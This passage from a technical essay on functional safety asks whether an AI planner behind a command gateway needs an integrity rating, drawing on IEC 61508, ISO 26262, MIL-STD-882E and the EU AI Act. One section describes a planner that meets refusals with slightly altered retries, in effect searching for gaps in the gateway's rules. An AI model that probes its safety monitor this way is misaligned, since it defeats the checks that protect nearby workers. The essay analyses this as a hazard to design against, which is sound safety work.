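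The Therac-25 radiation therapy machine reused some software from earlier machines, including at least one fault. If an operator corrected the treatment settings quickly, the software could miss part of the change and leave the machine in a mixture of two modes. It could then fire a beam of X-ray strength without the parts in place that normally spread and weaken it. The Therac-20 had the same fault, but its interlocks cut off the beam and blew fuses. Operators had to replace the fuses, but no patient was harmed.

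Another fault affected a safety check in the software. The program checked the position of a beam component only when a counter was not zero. The counter could hold only the values from 0 to 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass and the program skipped the check. If the operator pressed the set button at that moment, the beam could fire with the component in the wrong place. The software was both the controller and the gateway, so nothing independent could catch the error.

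AECL's 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25 excluded programming errors. It gave a probability of 10⁻¹¹ that the computer would select the wrong energy and 4 × 10⁻⁹ that it would select the wrong mode. The case closely fits Brown's explanation of the limit in IEC 61508, because an unrealistic claim for the control system made separate protection look unnecessary. Under the conditions the IEC published in 1998, the machine's software would have failed the separation requirement and been classed as safety-related, with a SIL that matched its makers' claims for it.

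## The view that the gateway lowers the planner's rating but leaves it duties

The makers of the Therac-25 claimed far more for their software than they could support. A designer can avoid that mistake by making no safety claim for the planner, or by making a modest claim and supporting it. Under the graded view, the designer makes the modest claim. Because the gateway stops dangerous commands, the planner can have a lower integrity rating than it would need on its own, but it must still meet some requirements.

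The best argument for this view is that engineers design the gateway around assumptions about the planner, for instance that it sends one message a minute and does not respond to a refusal with forty slightly different versions of the same command. If these assumptions are wrong, the gateway may test itself too rarely or receive inputs that nobody tried during development, so somebody has to keep them true. HSE's advice to design and maintain unrated control systems properly is sound but too general to ensure this.

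Four existing schemes, from process plants, cars, general functional safety and the US military, give this kind of partial credit. They would treat the robot cell's planner quite differently from one another.

### The factor of 10 in IEC 61511

IEC 61511 applies the principles of IEC 61508 to process plants. The ordinary control system, which IEC 61511 calls the basic process control system, does not have to meet the standard, but a plant may still count on it for limited protection. Ed Marszal, a member of the US committee for the standard, explains on a podcast by the consultancy Kenexis that the plant may claim a risk reduction of at most a factor of 10. The designer therefore assumes that the control system fails to protect at least one time in ten. A plant that wants to claim more has to build the control system to IEC 61511.

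Marszal's example is a fired heater, in which liquid flows through tubes inside a firebox. If the flow drops, the tubes overheat and can burst. The safety system shuts off the fuel, but operators then have to purge the firebox and relight it, which takes a long time. Many plants therefore let the control system act first by turning the flame down to a minimum until the flow returns. This control action makes the plant safer, so plants can claim the factor of 10 for it.

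The credit can lower the SIL required of the shutdown function by one level. Suppose the pump fails once in five years and the tolerable rate of burst tubes is one in 10,000 years. The shutdown function alone would need a PFD of 5 × 10⁻⁴, which is in the SIL 3 band. If the control system qualifies for a risk reduction factor of 10, the shutdown function needs a PFD of only 5 × 10⁻³, which is in the SIL 2 band.

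The credit is harder to justify when the control system causes the problem. If a faulty flow sensor makes the control system reduce the flow, the system cannot rely on the same sensor to trigger the minimum flame. In one accident scenario, the standard allows at most the cause and one protective action to pass through the control system, or two protective actions if the cause lies elsewhere. Marszal's fault-tree calculations support this limit. Two protective actions that share only a central processor can reach a combined factor of 100, but the shared processor keeps them from reaching 1,000.

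An AI planner that ran the heater could be credited with the factor of 10 for turning down the flame after a pump failure, but hardly for refraining from dangerous flame settings, because the planner itself would then be the cause of the hazard. The same problem arises in the robot cell, where the planner's own commands start many of the hazardous events. An exception is when a person steps into the path of a movement that was harmless when it started. A planner that slowed the arm in such cases would serve a function similar to that of the minimum flame.

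Machine designers cannot simply claim the same credit, however. IEC TS 63394, a 2023 specification that gives guidance on applying ISO 13849-1 and the related standard IEC 62061, excludes process control systems as a means of risk reduction. Under ISO 13849, a planner credited with slowing the arm would instead need a performance level (PL).

### Decomposition in ISO 26262

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. Its automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) run from A to D, with D the most demanding. Below A is QM (quality management), for which the developer's ordinary quality procedures are enough. Part 9 of the standard, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), has rules for splitting one safety requirement between two elements. Under the definition in Microchip's *System Design Approach*, the two elements must be sufficiently independent and serve the same safety goal. Each may then have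 a lower ASIL than the original requirement.

No Magic, a maker of modelling software, lists three permitted splits for ASIL D:

- C(D) and A(D);
- B(D) and B(D);
- D(D) and QM(D).

The letter before the brackets is the level to which engineers develop the element. The letter inside is the level of the original requirement.

The last split fits a gateway best. Suppose an AI planner drives a car, and the requirement not to accelerate into an obstacle is ASIL D. The gateway is rated D(D) and the planner QM(D). Without the gateway, the planner would need ASIL D, so the gateway lowers the planner's rating by four steps. The gateway itself must still meet ASIL D. A designer who wants a cheaper gateway could rate both B(D), but the planner would then have to meet ASIL B.

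The letter in brackets affects how the parts must be integrated. In a discussion on the website FS Micro, an engineer describes an ASIL B requirement split into QM(B) for the normal function and B(B) for the mechanism that monitors it, and notes that integrating the two must still follow ASIL B. Engineers could therefore develop a QM(D) planner under ordinary quality procedures, but they would have to integrate it with the gateway to ASIL D.

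The planner's low rating also depends on its independence from the gateway. According to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), both requirements inherit the initial ASIL if the designer cannot assign them to sufficiently independent elements. If an assessor finds one shared fault that the designer can't remove, the planner may go from QM to ASIL D.

Each of the two requirements must also achieve the safety goal independently, so a QM(D) planner must try to avoid obstacles even though nobody relies on it heavily. Without that task, there are no redundant requirements to split the rating between, and the gateway carries ASIL D alone, as on the first view.

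Decomposition at least addresses the right kind of failure, since a language model's dangerous proposals are systematic. *ASIL Decomposition* (2013), written by people who helped develop the standard, explains that the method concerns systematic failures and is not meant to lower the ASIL that hardware must meet for random failures. It also warns that some companies have applied the method in ways that do not fully match its intent.

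ISO 13849 has no equivalent notation. If the robot cell followed the same pattern, the gateway would keep PL d. The planner would need ordinary quality management, an instruction to stay away from people, and joint testing with the gateway to PL d.

### Synthesis in IEC 61508-2

Decomposition divides a demanding requirement, whereas a rule in IEC 61508-2 allows elements of modest systematic capability (SC) to be combined to reach a higher SC. Reeve (2014), in *Systematic Capability for Elements*, explains that a redundant combination can have an SC one level above that of its weakest element. Two SC 1 elements can give SC 2, but three SC 2 elements give only SC 3, because the gain is one level however many elements there are. The designer has to justify the independence of the elements with a common cause failure analysis appropriate to the SIL.

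Microchip's *Rationale* adds that the starting level must be SC 1, SC 2 or SC 3, and that an element may be used in this way only once. An engineer cannot combine SC 1 elements into SC 2 pairs and then combine those pairs to reach SC 3.

The robot cell's safety function requires SIL 2, so the gateway needs SC 2. An SC 1 gateway could be combined with the planner to reach SC 2 only if the planner also had SC 1. The rule can't be applied to a planner with no SC, and treating the planner as "SC 0" would limit the combination to SC 1, even with an SC 2 gateway. The matching clause in IEC 61511 is equally strict. *HFT and systematic capability in IEC 61508 and IEC 61511* (Ricque, 2013) quotes it as covering two devices that have each "been assessed as having SC N".

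The planner and gateway also fail a second condition. Kenexis' *Systematic Safety Integrity* quotes the 2010 text, under which a systematic fault in one element may defeat the safety function only in combination with a systematic fault in the other. A dangerous proposal from the planner meets this condition, because the gateway must also fail before the arm hits anyone, but a fault in the gateway can defeat the safety function by itself. If the gateway's check for people doesn't work and somebody steps in front of the moving arm, the arm keeps going even though the planner has made no mistake. The planner would be a real second element only if it watched for people and could stop the arm.

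Reeve lists three routes for a developer who still wants an SC for the planner. Route 1S follows the standard's development process from specification to validation. Route 2S relies on a record of successful use, and Route 3S is for existing software that meets a separate set of requirements in Part 3.

Route 1S suits a language model badly because the model's supplier did not train it from a safety specification. In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Braband of Siemens Mobility and Schäbe of the testing company TÜV Rheinland also point to a table in Part 3 that recommends against AI at SIL 2 to SIL 4. They read this recommendation as a warning about AI that corrects faults in a control system, not about AI built into the control function itself.

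The third edition will probably still require independence. The 2025 draft of Part 2, on iTeh Standards, keeps a clause on synthesis and adds an annex of requirements on common cause failure.

### Control categories in MIL-STD-882E

MIL-STD-882E is the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety, and its current version is the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). The standard sets the amount of software development work according to how much control the software has over a hazard. LDRA, which makes software testing tools, quotes the reason, which is that engineers cannot estimate reliability figures for software the way they can for hardware.

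A presentation from the NDIA, the US defence industry association, describes the procedure. For a specific hazard, engineers choose one of five control categories for the software. They combine the category with the severity of the possible accident to find a criticality index. The index determines the level of rigor, which is the minimum analysis and testing required for that software.

| Category | What the software controls | Index if an accident could kill |
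|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | commands hardware, with no chance of safe intervention | 1 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | commands hardware, with time for an independent safety mechanism to intervene | 1 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | issues commands that something else must complete, with independent protection against each hazard | 2 |
| 4. Influential | supplies safety information, but no operator action is needed to avoid an accident | 3 |
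| 5. No safety impact | nothing related to safety | 5 |

A gateway could move the robot cell's planner from category 1 to category 3, because the gateway has to complete each command. But category 3 requires independent protection against each hazardous condition. If the gateway checks only speed, the planner is in category 3 for fast movements but stays in category 1 for slow movements that trap people. This feature of the scheme is useful because the planner's category changes only for hazards that the gateway addresses.

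Lowering the planner's rating from index 1 to index 2 would save its developers little work. According to another presentation from the NDIA, index 1 requires analysis of the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing, and index 2 drops only the code analysis. Reading the code would reveal little about a language model anyway, because its behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers. The developers would still have to do all the other tasks. If they don't complete them, the programme has to assign the hazard a risk level based on the incomplete work.

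Category 5 would involve much less work. An Air Force (2026) supplement for one of its test centres requires only a statement that Category 5 software has no safety impact. That statement would be hard to write for a planner whose commands move a robot arm.

The same NDIA presentation notes that analysts typically set the probability of software failure to 1 in fault trees, because they have no good figure for it. The Pentagon's scheme can therefore require a lot of work on the planner even when analysts assume in their fault trees that it always fails.

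### Evidence for a claimed failure rate

A designer may want to claim a failure rate for the planner, either to get numerical credit or to support an SC through Route 2S. The obvious rate to try first is 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, the lowest that IEC 61508 allows a designer to claim for a control system outside its requirements.

If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate *λ*, the probability of seeing none in *T* hours is *e*^(−*λT*). To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is no higher than *λ*, testers need this probability to be at most 5 per cent, so *T* must be at least ln 20 / *λ*, or about 3 / *λ*. For a rate of 10⁻⁵ an hour, the planner must run for about 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure.

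| Claimed rate (per hour) | Failure-free hours | On one machine | On 100 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁵ | 34 years | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁶ | 340 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁷ | 3,400 years | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁸ | 34,000 years | 340 years |

One dangerous failure during the trial would raise the first figure to about 470,000 hours, or 54 years on a single machine. Blocked commands count as failures because the claim is about what the planner proposes. These are easy to count from the gateway's refusals, but the total will omit any dangerous command that the gateway does not recognise unless somebody notices it.

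Braband and Schäbe put the failure-free hours needed at 3 × 10⁶ for SIL 1 and 3 × 10⁸ for SIL 4. By the formula above, these correspond to 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁸ failures an hour. The two figures are not quite comparable, because 10⁻⁶ is at the strict end of the SIL 1 band and 10⁻⁸ is at the lenient end of the SIL 4 band. At the lenient end of SIL 1, 300,000 hours would be enough. Braband and Schäbe conclude that such totals are hard to reach in practice and that assessors will have to analyse the model itself.

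They also suggest giving the AI a share of the permitted failures. For a SIL 1 function with a PFD of 0.1, the designer could allow 0.05 for the hardware and 0.05 for the algorithm. In their example, the algorithm sorts objects into two groups by one normally distributed measurement, so they can calculate its error rate, including the uncertainty from limited training data. Nobody has a comparable formula for a language model that plans a robot's work.

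Braband and Schäbe think an extensive assessment can be avoided if either the AI has no critical consequences or a simpler system with the necessary SIL checks its decisions and blocks the dangerous ones. The simpler system is a command gateway, and they expect it to take "full responsibility for safety". Their position supports the first view more than the graded one, because it gives the AI no credit for safety.

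#### Model updates

Failure-free hours count only if the planner stays the same. Braband and Schäbe require all copies of the system to be similar and to work in similar environments. When a supplier changes a relay's plastic casing, an engineer can argue that the contacts are unaffected and keep the old data. But a new version of a language model may differ in any of its responses, and neither the supplier nor the user can list the differences, so the safe assumption is that the count returns to zero.

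This makes even the least demanding failure rate difficult to demonstrate. A hundred robot cells would need to run continuously for 125 days without a failure to support a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. If the supplier replaces the model every three months, no version runs long enough to complete the test.

The owner can keep one version of the planner for several years, but its surroundings may still change. *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) lists several such changes, including input data that drift from the training data, a new camera with a different resolution, and changes to the software that supplies the AI with information.

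After an update, old records can help test the new version of the planner, but they do not establish its failure rate. Over 300,000 hours, a cell's planner sends 18 million commands. Engineers could give the new version the same inputs and compare its proposals with the old ones, which would probably expose many new mistakes. The comparison would not show what happens after the new version proposes a different command, because that command would have left the robot and its parts in a different position.

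### The duties that remain

The graded view is more convincing when the planner's remaining duties can be checked without a failure rate. Process plants already have such duties. Marszal explains on the Kenexis podcast that a plant claiming the factor of 10 must document the protective action, test it at suitable intervals, secure it against tampering and manage any changes to it. In January 2025 his committee was working on a standard, ISA 84.91.03, that would set out these requirements for low-integrity protective layers and make them lighter than those for a safety function with a SIL.

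The first duty of the robot cell's planner is to send its proposals at a rate of at most one message a minute, in the fixed format that the gateway checks. The designer has to keep free text out of the message, because a speed of 250 millimetres per second is easier to check than a word like "carefully".

The designer also has to define what the planner does after a refusal. Suppose the gateway refuses a movement to tray 4 because someone is standing beside it. A planner built to finish its task may try again with the target shifted by a centimetre, then by two. These retries amount to an unintended search for a gap in the gateway's rules. It is better to require the planner to choose another task or wait until the scanner reports a change. After three refusals in a row, the gateway stops accepting commands and the cell calls an operator.

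The design also needs a fallback for a planner that fails completely. Myklebust and colleagues adapt an architecture from TR 5469 in which a supervisory component monitors the AI's outputs and switches to a simple backup system if they leave the safe range. They propose separating monitoring from supervision and giving supervision to a person. In the robot cell, the backup only has to stop the arm, but a plant that needs active cooling requires a conventional controller as its backup.

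The gateway should also log every proposal, its decision on each, the sensor readings at that moment and the version of the planner, and keep the log where the planner cannot change it. If refusals rise from two a day to thirty after an update, the owner can see from the log that something is wrong, even though nobody has been hurt.

The last duty is to control versions of the planner. For a language model, the version includes the instructions and tool descriptions it receives and the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. For safety-related systems, the 2025 draft of IEC 61508-2, on iTeh Standards, requires unique identification of every relevant item, including development tools. It also requires procedures to prevent unauthorised changes and a formal record of each release. An owner could meet the same requirements for an unrated planner with little effort, but not if the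 planner is a hosted model that its supplier can change without notice.

### Whether the duties amount to a rating

One objection to the graded view is that these duties are a rating under another name. Systematic capability is also largely a list of prescribed work that gets stricter as the possible harm increases. If the planner's developers must do certain work and an assessor checks it, calling the work "duties" may only help them avoid the harder requirements.

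The objection is correct for some of the schemes. MIL-STD-882E's level of rigor applies to the software and increases with the severity of the accident, so it is effectively a rating. The factor of 10 in IEC 61511 is close to a rating too. In the heater example, the shutdown function went from SIL 3 to SIL 2 because the plant relied on the control system. If the control system doesn't actually reduce risk by a factor of 10, the shutdown function is too weak.

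In the robot cell, by contrast, the gateway needs PL d whether or not the planner fulfils its duties. A designer can check whether a rating depends on a duty by removing the duty from the safety case and working out the gateway's required level again. If the level rises, the planner was performing part of the safety function, and the designer has to show that it can do so. If the level stays the same, the duty is good engineering practice, but no rating depends on it.

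Deleting the limit on the message rate would not change the required PL, but it could prevent a Category 2 gateway from achieving that level, because more demands require more frequent self-tests. But if the gateway enforces the limit, it becomes part of the gateway's design and is covered by the gateway's rating. The gateway can enforce the message format and count refusals in the same way.

The gateway cannot easily enforce version control. It can check a version number in each message, but that number comes from the planner's side and may be wrong. An unnoticed update matters most to a designer who has relied on 300,000 failure-free hours, because those hours are evidence only for the version that ran them.

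For machinery, the graded view offers less of a reduction than its name suggests. ISO 13849 has no intermediate rating for a planner behind a gateway, and IEC 61508 gives no credit for an element without a systematic capability (SC). The duties are still worth having, mainly because they keep the gateway working under the conditions engineers designed it for.

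## The view that the planner must be rated by the harm its commands can cause

Under the first two views, the gateway counts in the planner's favour. Under the strict view, the planner's rating must match the worst harm its commands could cause, and the gateway is extra protection that doesn't change this rating. In the robot cell, a language model whose commands can swing the arm at a person would need SIL 2, or PL d, as would a conventional program in its place.

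Supporters of this view point out that the planner chooses almost every movement of the arm and that the gateway passes nearly all of them. They argue that an assessor who rates only the gateway ignores the component that largely determines what the arm does.

### The control system as a black box

Braband and Schäbe give the simplest argument for rating the planner. A control system takes in sensor signals and operates actuators, and engineers analyse its hazards by working out what happens when it behaves wrongly. They can treat the system as a black box for this analysis, because the SIL follows from the consequences of failure whether the system contains relays, ordinary code or a neural network. Only the rules for assessing whether the system achieves that SIL may differ between technologies.

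They apply this to several uses of AI. A nursing robot that carries patients or gives out medicine would surely need a SIL, and so would a self-driving system. Whether speech recognition needs one depends on what the rest of the system does with the recognised words. An assistance system normally needs no SIL if a human can always override it. The planner in the robot cell is closer to the nursing robot, because nobody reviews its commands before the arm moves.

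On this view, a manufacturer cannot treat a language model as exempt from rating just because the standards offer no method for rating one. A crushed hand is just as serious whatever software moved the arm, and the difficulty of achieving a rating does not show that the system can do without one.

Much depends on whether the engineer assesses the planner alone or together with the gateway. A wrong command from the planner alone means that the arm hits somebody, but with the gateway included it usually means a refusal and a short delay. Supporters of the strict view assess the planner alone, and they can point to the risk graph in ISO 13849, which measures the risk before any safety function is in place. Braband and Schäbe are less strict. They make the expected SIL depend on the consequences of failure and on whether other ways of reducing the risk are available.

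### The AI's share of the permitted failures

Engineers normally assume that software is deterministic and that its faults are systematic. If the developers follow the standard, the remaining faults count as acceptable and add nothing to the calculated failure rate. Braband and Schäbe argue that a trained model differs because its parameters are estimated from a sample of data, so some of its decisions will be wrong even if everybody did the work properly. The designer therefore has to reserve part of the permitted dangerous failures for the model.

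In their sorting example, the program calls an object "left" if its measurement is at or below a threshold *z*, and "right" otherwise. Suppose the dangerous mistake is to call a left object "right". If the measurements of left objects follow a normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation *σ*, the probability of this mistake is

*α* = 1 − Φ((*z* − *m*)/*σ*),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Engineers know *m* and *σ* only from samples, so they use pessimistic limits for both. Each limit has a probability *γ* of not being pessimistic enough, which brings the total charge to *α* + 2*γ*. For a SIL 1 function in which the algorithm may use half of the permitted PFD of 0.1, Braband and Schäbe set *α* to 0.025 and *γ* to 0.0125. The threshold then has to be 1.96 standard deviations above the mean.

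With the same proportions at SIL 4, where the PFD may not exceed 10⁻⁴, *α* is 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ and the threshold is about 4.06 standard deviations above the mean. The program is a thousand times more reliable, but the threshold is only about twice as far from the mean. This result depends entirely on the assumption that the measurements follow a normal distribution far from the mean, where a sample contains almost no data. Braband and Schäbe call the example academic for this reason.

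The robot cell shows how small a planner's share of the allowed failure rate would be. Suppose the planner took over the safety controller's task of keeping the arm away from people. The scanner and the drive circuits together fail dangerously 4 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour, which leaves 6 × 10⁻⁷ before the function drops out of PL d. If half of that goes to the planner's computer, the model may issue at most 3 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous commands an hour, or one in 200 million at 60 commands an hour.

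An average of this kind would mean little for a language model, because its mistakes cluster. If a misleading order note causes a dangerous command, the model may send the same command every time it reads the note. IEC 61508 classes such a failure as systematic and does not count it in the PFH. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) describes the statistical evaluation of safety-related software as controversial. The budget is still useful in one respect, because designers who rely on a trained model for safety cannot enter zero for its errors as they do for conventional software.

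### When safety depends on a command being issued

The case for rating the planner is strongest where the danger comes from a missing command. Many plants need action to reach or keep a safe state, and a gateway cannot prevent harm by refusing commands when the planner fails to send a needed one.

A chemical reactor might have a reaction that starts to run away once every two years and an emergency cooling valve that only the planner can open. If the plant can tolerate one runaway in 1,000 years, the emergency cooling function may fail on at most two demands in 1,000. This is a PFD of 2 × 10⁻³, which is in the SIL 2 band. The function consists of a temperature sensor, the planner and the valve, so the planner has to meet the SIL 2 requirements. A gateway that blocks every harmful command would not change this.

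An engineer can find such cases by asking what happens if the planner stops sending commands. In the robot cell, this is harmless because the gateway stops the arm by itself when somebody steps in. In the reactor, it leads to an explosion unless another component opens the valve.

Aircraft are a clear example, because they cannot stop in the air. In 1989, United Airlines Flight 232 lost all its aerodynamic controls, and its crew had to steer with engine thrust. Ladkin recounts how NASA later flew a similar airliner on thrust alone, using software that converted the pilots' usual control inputs into engine commands. In the early 2000s, NASA also flew a modified F-15 fighter whose adaptive control system used a neural network. One aim was to keep the pilot's normal controls working after the loss of some control surfaces. An aircraft in that state keeps needing good commands, and a gateway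 that only refused bad ones would leave the pilot without control. NASA flew with human pilots over a sparsely populated desert, so the project is not evidence that such a network could obtain an integrity rating.

A fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 also involved a missing command. An experimental Uber car struck a woman walking her bicycle across the road. Its sensors had detected her, but in the last five seconds the software kept changing its classification of her, and it did not brake until a fraction of a second before the collision. Volvo had built the car with automatic braking, but this was disabled because Uber used its own software instead. The accident supports the strict view because safety depended on a learned system issuing a command in time. A designer can reduce that dependence, as an independent brake would have done here.

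Under TR 5469, a planner that has to issue a safety command moves from usage level C or D to A1, the level for AI that can make automated decisions inside a safety-related system. But the Bureau of Indian Standards text places AI at level C if it clearly provides additional risk reduction and the risk stays acceptable when the AI fails. For example, the robot cell's planner stays at level C if it slows the arm when somebody approaches and the gateway would slow the arm anyway.

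### What rating a planner could obtain

Engineers can treat the planner as a black box when they determine the SIL it needs, but not when they try to show that it achieves that SIL. Ladkin notes that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle software whose internal structure and operation are hard to analyze. The strict view can therefore require a planner to meet SIL 2 when nobody can demonstrate that it does.

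Braband and Schäbe want the developer to disclose the model to the assessor, who would check it against established physical or mathematical theory, or against other accepted models, such as those used for braking curves. This might work for a small model with a few inputs. But there is no theory of this kind to check a language model against, and many suppliers do not disclose the parameters or the training data.

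Braband and Schäbe illustrate what could go wrong with the example of fitting a straight line to data. In 1973 the statistician Francis Anscombe constructed four sets of points whose summary statistics match to at least two decimal places. A straight line suits one set well. Another set follows a curve, a third contains an outlier that tilts the line, and in the fourth a single remote point determines the slope. An assessor who saw only the statistics could not tell the sets apart. A planner's average test score has the same weakness, because a planner that gets 99.9 per cent of its commands right may make scattered small errors or may always fail in one situation.

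They therefore ask that either the model classifies all of its training data correctly or the developer can calculate its error probability well. Counting errors is not enough, since some are far more dangerous than others. The first option hardly makes sense for a language model used as a planner, because its supplier trained it mostly on general text rather than on commands labelled safe or dangerous for this cell. The second would require the developer to model every situation that can arise in the cell.

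The universal approximation theorem doesn't guarantee that a trained neural network will follow safety rules. It shows that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, but safety rules often contain jumps. In the robot cell, the permitted speed falls from 800 to 250 millimetres per second the moment somebody crosses a line on the floor. The theorem also shows only that a suitable network exists, and training may not find it.

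Braband and Schäbe end with an open challenge to find checkable assumptions that would support a safety argument to a recognised standard for a simple case. In this case, each point in a plane belongs to one of two groups, and a safety-related decision depends on telling the groups apart. A planner that reads free text and directs a robot is far harder to assess. Braband and Schäbe conclude that if no such assumptions exist even for the simple case, at least some types of AI cannot be used for safety-related tasks.

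#### The old entry against AI

The current edition of IEC 61508-3 lists AI in Table A.2, which grades software architecture techniques for each SIL. Braband and Schäbe quote the entry "artificial intelligence / fault correction", which is graded NR (not recommended) from SIL 2 to SIL 4. Dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system rearranges itself while running, has the same grade. A designer may still use a technique graded NR, but has to justify it in the safety planning and agree the justification with the assessor.

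The accompanying description in IEC 61508-7 covers AI that forecasts faults, corrects them and supports maintenance, using rules that engineers can derive from the specification and check against it. This fits the rule-based expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s much better than a language model. Braband and Schäbe make a good case for limiting the entry to AI that corrects faults in the control system, since such corrections would make the system unpredictable.

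Even on this narrow reading, some planners would come close to being covered by the entry. If a sensor on the gripper fails and the planner finds a way to continue without it, the planner is correcting a fault in the control system. A designer who wants to stay outside the entry can have the cell stop and call a technician instead.

The European standard for railway software, EN 50716, has a similar entry in its table of techniques, which neither recommends nor discourages AI and machine learning at basic integrity, the level below SIL 1. According to *Railway Applications*, the responsible working group plans an amendment that acknowledges AI's potential in areas that are not safety-critical and gives examples. This would make AI easier to use outside the safety functions but would not offer a way to rate it within them.

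#### The third edition and TS 22440

The third edition of IEC 61508 will replace this brief treatment with the technology classes from TR 5469. The 2025 draft scope of Part 1, on BSI's website, covers Class I software. It also covers Class II when used together with ISO/IEC TS 22440, but it does not cover Class III.

The draft scope of Part 3, also on BSI's website, seems to differ. It says the standard applies to Class I and then, after a semicolon, lists Classes II and III without any condition. Read literally, that wording would extend the software requirements to Class III software that Part 1 leaves out.

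This is more likely to be a drafting error than a decision to admit Class III. The sentence seems to be missing words after the semicolon, and the drafts are also inconsistent elsewhere. For the definitions of the classes, Part 1 refers to clauses 3.2.15 to 3.2.17 of Part 4, while Part 3 refers to clauses 3.2.14 to 3.2.16. In the draft of Part 4 on iTeh Standards, clause 3.2.17 defines a way of verifying the output of software tools. The draft of Part 3 also applies only to systems within the scope of Parts 1 and 2, so the narrower wording in Part 1 would probably prevail. Designers should check the published text before relying on either version.

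That text is not yet available. According to Genorma, voting on the final drafts of Parts 1 and 3 closes on 13 November 2026. Genorma's listing for Part 1 mentions a clarification of the scope concerning AI. The list of main changes to Part 3 does not mention AI, so it is unclear from the list whether Table A.2 will keep its old entry. One item is "guidance on data driven systems", but in IEC 61508 this phrase means software that engineers configure with data, such as a table of limits, not machine learning.

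Two other changes could help a developer rate the software under a planner, such as an operating system or a communications library. Part 3 will incorporate an existing specification on software reuse and extend it to the requirements for SC 3 and SC 4. According to Genorma, Part 7 will have revised guidance on evidence from previous use. These changes would help less with the language model itself, because evidence from use still requires long failure-free operation of an unchanged version.

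The treatment of Class II software depends on TS 22440. TS 22440-1 is to set requirements for AI inside a safety function, for conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, and for AI as a development tool. A planner with a gateway could fall under either of the first two categories. ISO/IEC had not finished the part with examples by April 2026, so manufacturers can use the drafts to prepare but cannot yet claim conformity with a finished set of requirements.

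The underlying report, TR 5469, may also be unsuited to planners. Ladkin objects that it describes AI as a model that holds knowledge and an algorithm that queries it to produce something like a prediction. An adaptive flight controller outputs commands to actuators, so in his view the report's reasoning doesn't automatically apply to it. A planner's command messages are closer to the flight controller's output than to a prediction. But the objection is weaker than it first appears, because TR 5469 gives prediction only as an example, and the Bureau of Indian Standards text refers to a model and its parameters rather than to a model and an algorithm. Ladkin also excludes language models from his discussion.

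A planner built from a small, analysable model might therefore qualify as Class II and obtain a systematic capability once TS 22440 is complete. A planner based on a large language model would more likely fall into Class III and receive no rating. A designer who accepts the strict view would then have to keep the language model away from any machine that could seriously injure people, or use it only to advise an operator.

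### Safety components in EU law

The EU's AI Act contains a test that resembles the strict view. The version adopted in 2024 defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or one whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property. The robot cell's planner performs no safety function, but it is arguably a safety component under the second part of the definition if a wrong command from it can injure someone.

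The definition does not make every such planner a high-risk AI system. Under the 2024 text, a planner in a product such as machinery is high-risk only if the product must also undergo a third-party conformity assessment. Myklebust and colleagues quote a separate list, which covers safety components in the operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Recital 55 of the Act describes the infrastructure components as directly protecting people or the infrastructure without being necessary for the system to function. A planner that runs a waterworks is necessary for the waterworks to function, so this description fits it poorly.

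The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, came into force on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it postpones the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It also changes other parts of the Act, so a manufacturer should use the amended text to determine what counts as a safety component and how the Act applies to machinery.

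The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, which applies from January 2027, defines a safety component more narrowly. The component may be software, but it must be intended to fulfil a safety function, its failure must endanger people, and its maker must place it on the market separately. The machine must also be able to run without it, or with an ordinary component in its place. The robot cell's planner meets hardly any of these conditions. If it performs no safety function, the definition does not cover it, however dangerous its commands might be.

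The Machinery Regulation places a duty on the control system as a whole. A control system that has fully or partially self-evolving behaviour and operates with some autonomy must not cause the machine to act beyond its defined task and movement space. This duty would cover a planner that continues to learn in the factory. It is less clear whether it covers a language model that stopped learning before delivery, because the Regulation does not define "self-evolving". The manufacturer can meet the duty with a gateway that confines the arm to a fixed space and a fixed list of operations.

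Self-evolving systems that use machine learning to ensure safety functions also need a third-party assessment. This requirement gives manufacturers a practical reason to keep the planner out of the safety function. However, neither law sets a SIL or a PL. The AI Act requires measures such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, so a planner could be legally classed as high-risk without having an integrity rating.

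### The reply from the gateway

The black-box argument and the second part of the AI Act's definition both depend on what happens when the planner malfunctions. If an effective gateway stands between the planner and the drives, it refuses dangerous commands, and the malfunction endangers nobody. Braband and Schäbe accept this themselves when they allow a simpler rated system to check the AI's decisions in place of an extensive assessment of the AI.

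Supporters of the strict view are right that the risk graph measures the risk without protection. But the level it produces applies to the safety function, and the designer assigns it to the parts that perform that function. Assigning it to the planner as well would count the same harm twice.

The effect is large in the robot cell. Suppose the planner met SIL 2 and issued 5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous commands an hour. Suppose the protective chain fails dangerously 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour and a yearly test reveals any such failure. The chain would be out of action about 0.2 per cent of the time. If the two fail independently, a dangerous command would coincide with a failed chain about 10⁻⁹ times an hour, a thousandth of the SIL 2 limit. The risk graph does not require that much protection from the planner's commands.

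The calculation applies only to dangerous commands that a working gateway can recognise. Suppose one command in a million is dangerous in a way that the gateway's rules and sensors do not cover. At 60 commands an hour, the arm would carry out such a command 6 × 10⁻⁵ times an hour. That rate is in the PL a band, but the cell requires PL d, and a more reliable gateway would not reduce the rate. The black-box argument holds for these hazards because no safeguard would stop the planner's mistake from causing an injury.

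## Whether the gateway can recognise every dangerous command

The reply to the strict view depends on the gateway's coverage, the share of the planner's dangerous commands that a correctly working gateway can recognise. A higher rating doesn't increase coverage, so a gateway rated PL e could still miss half the dangerous commands.

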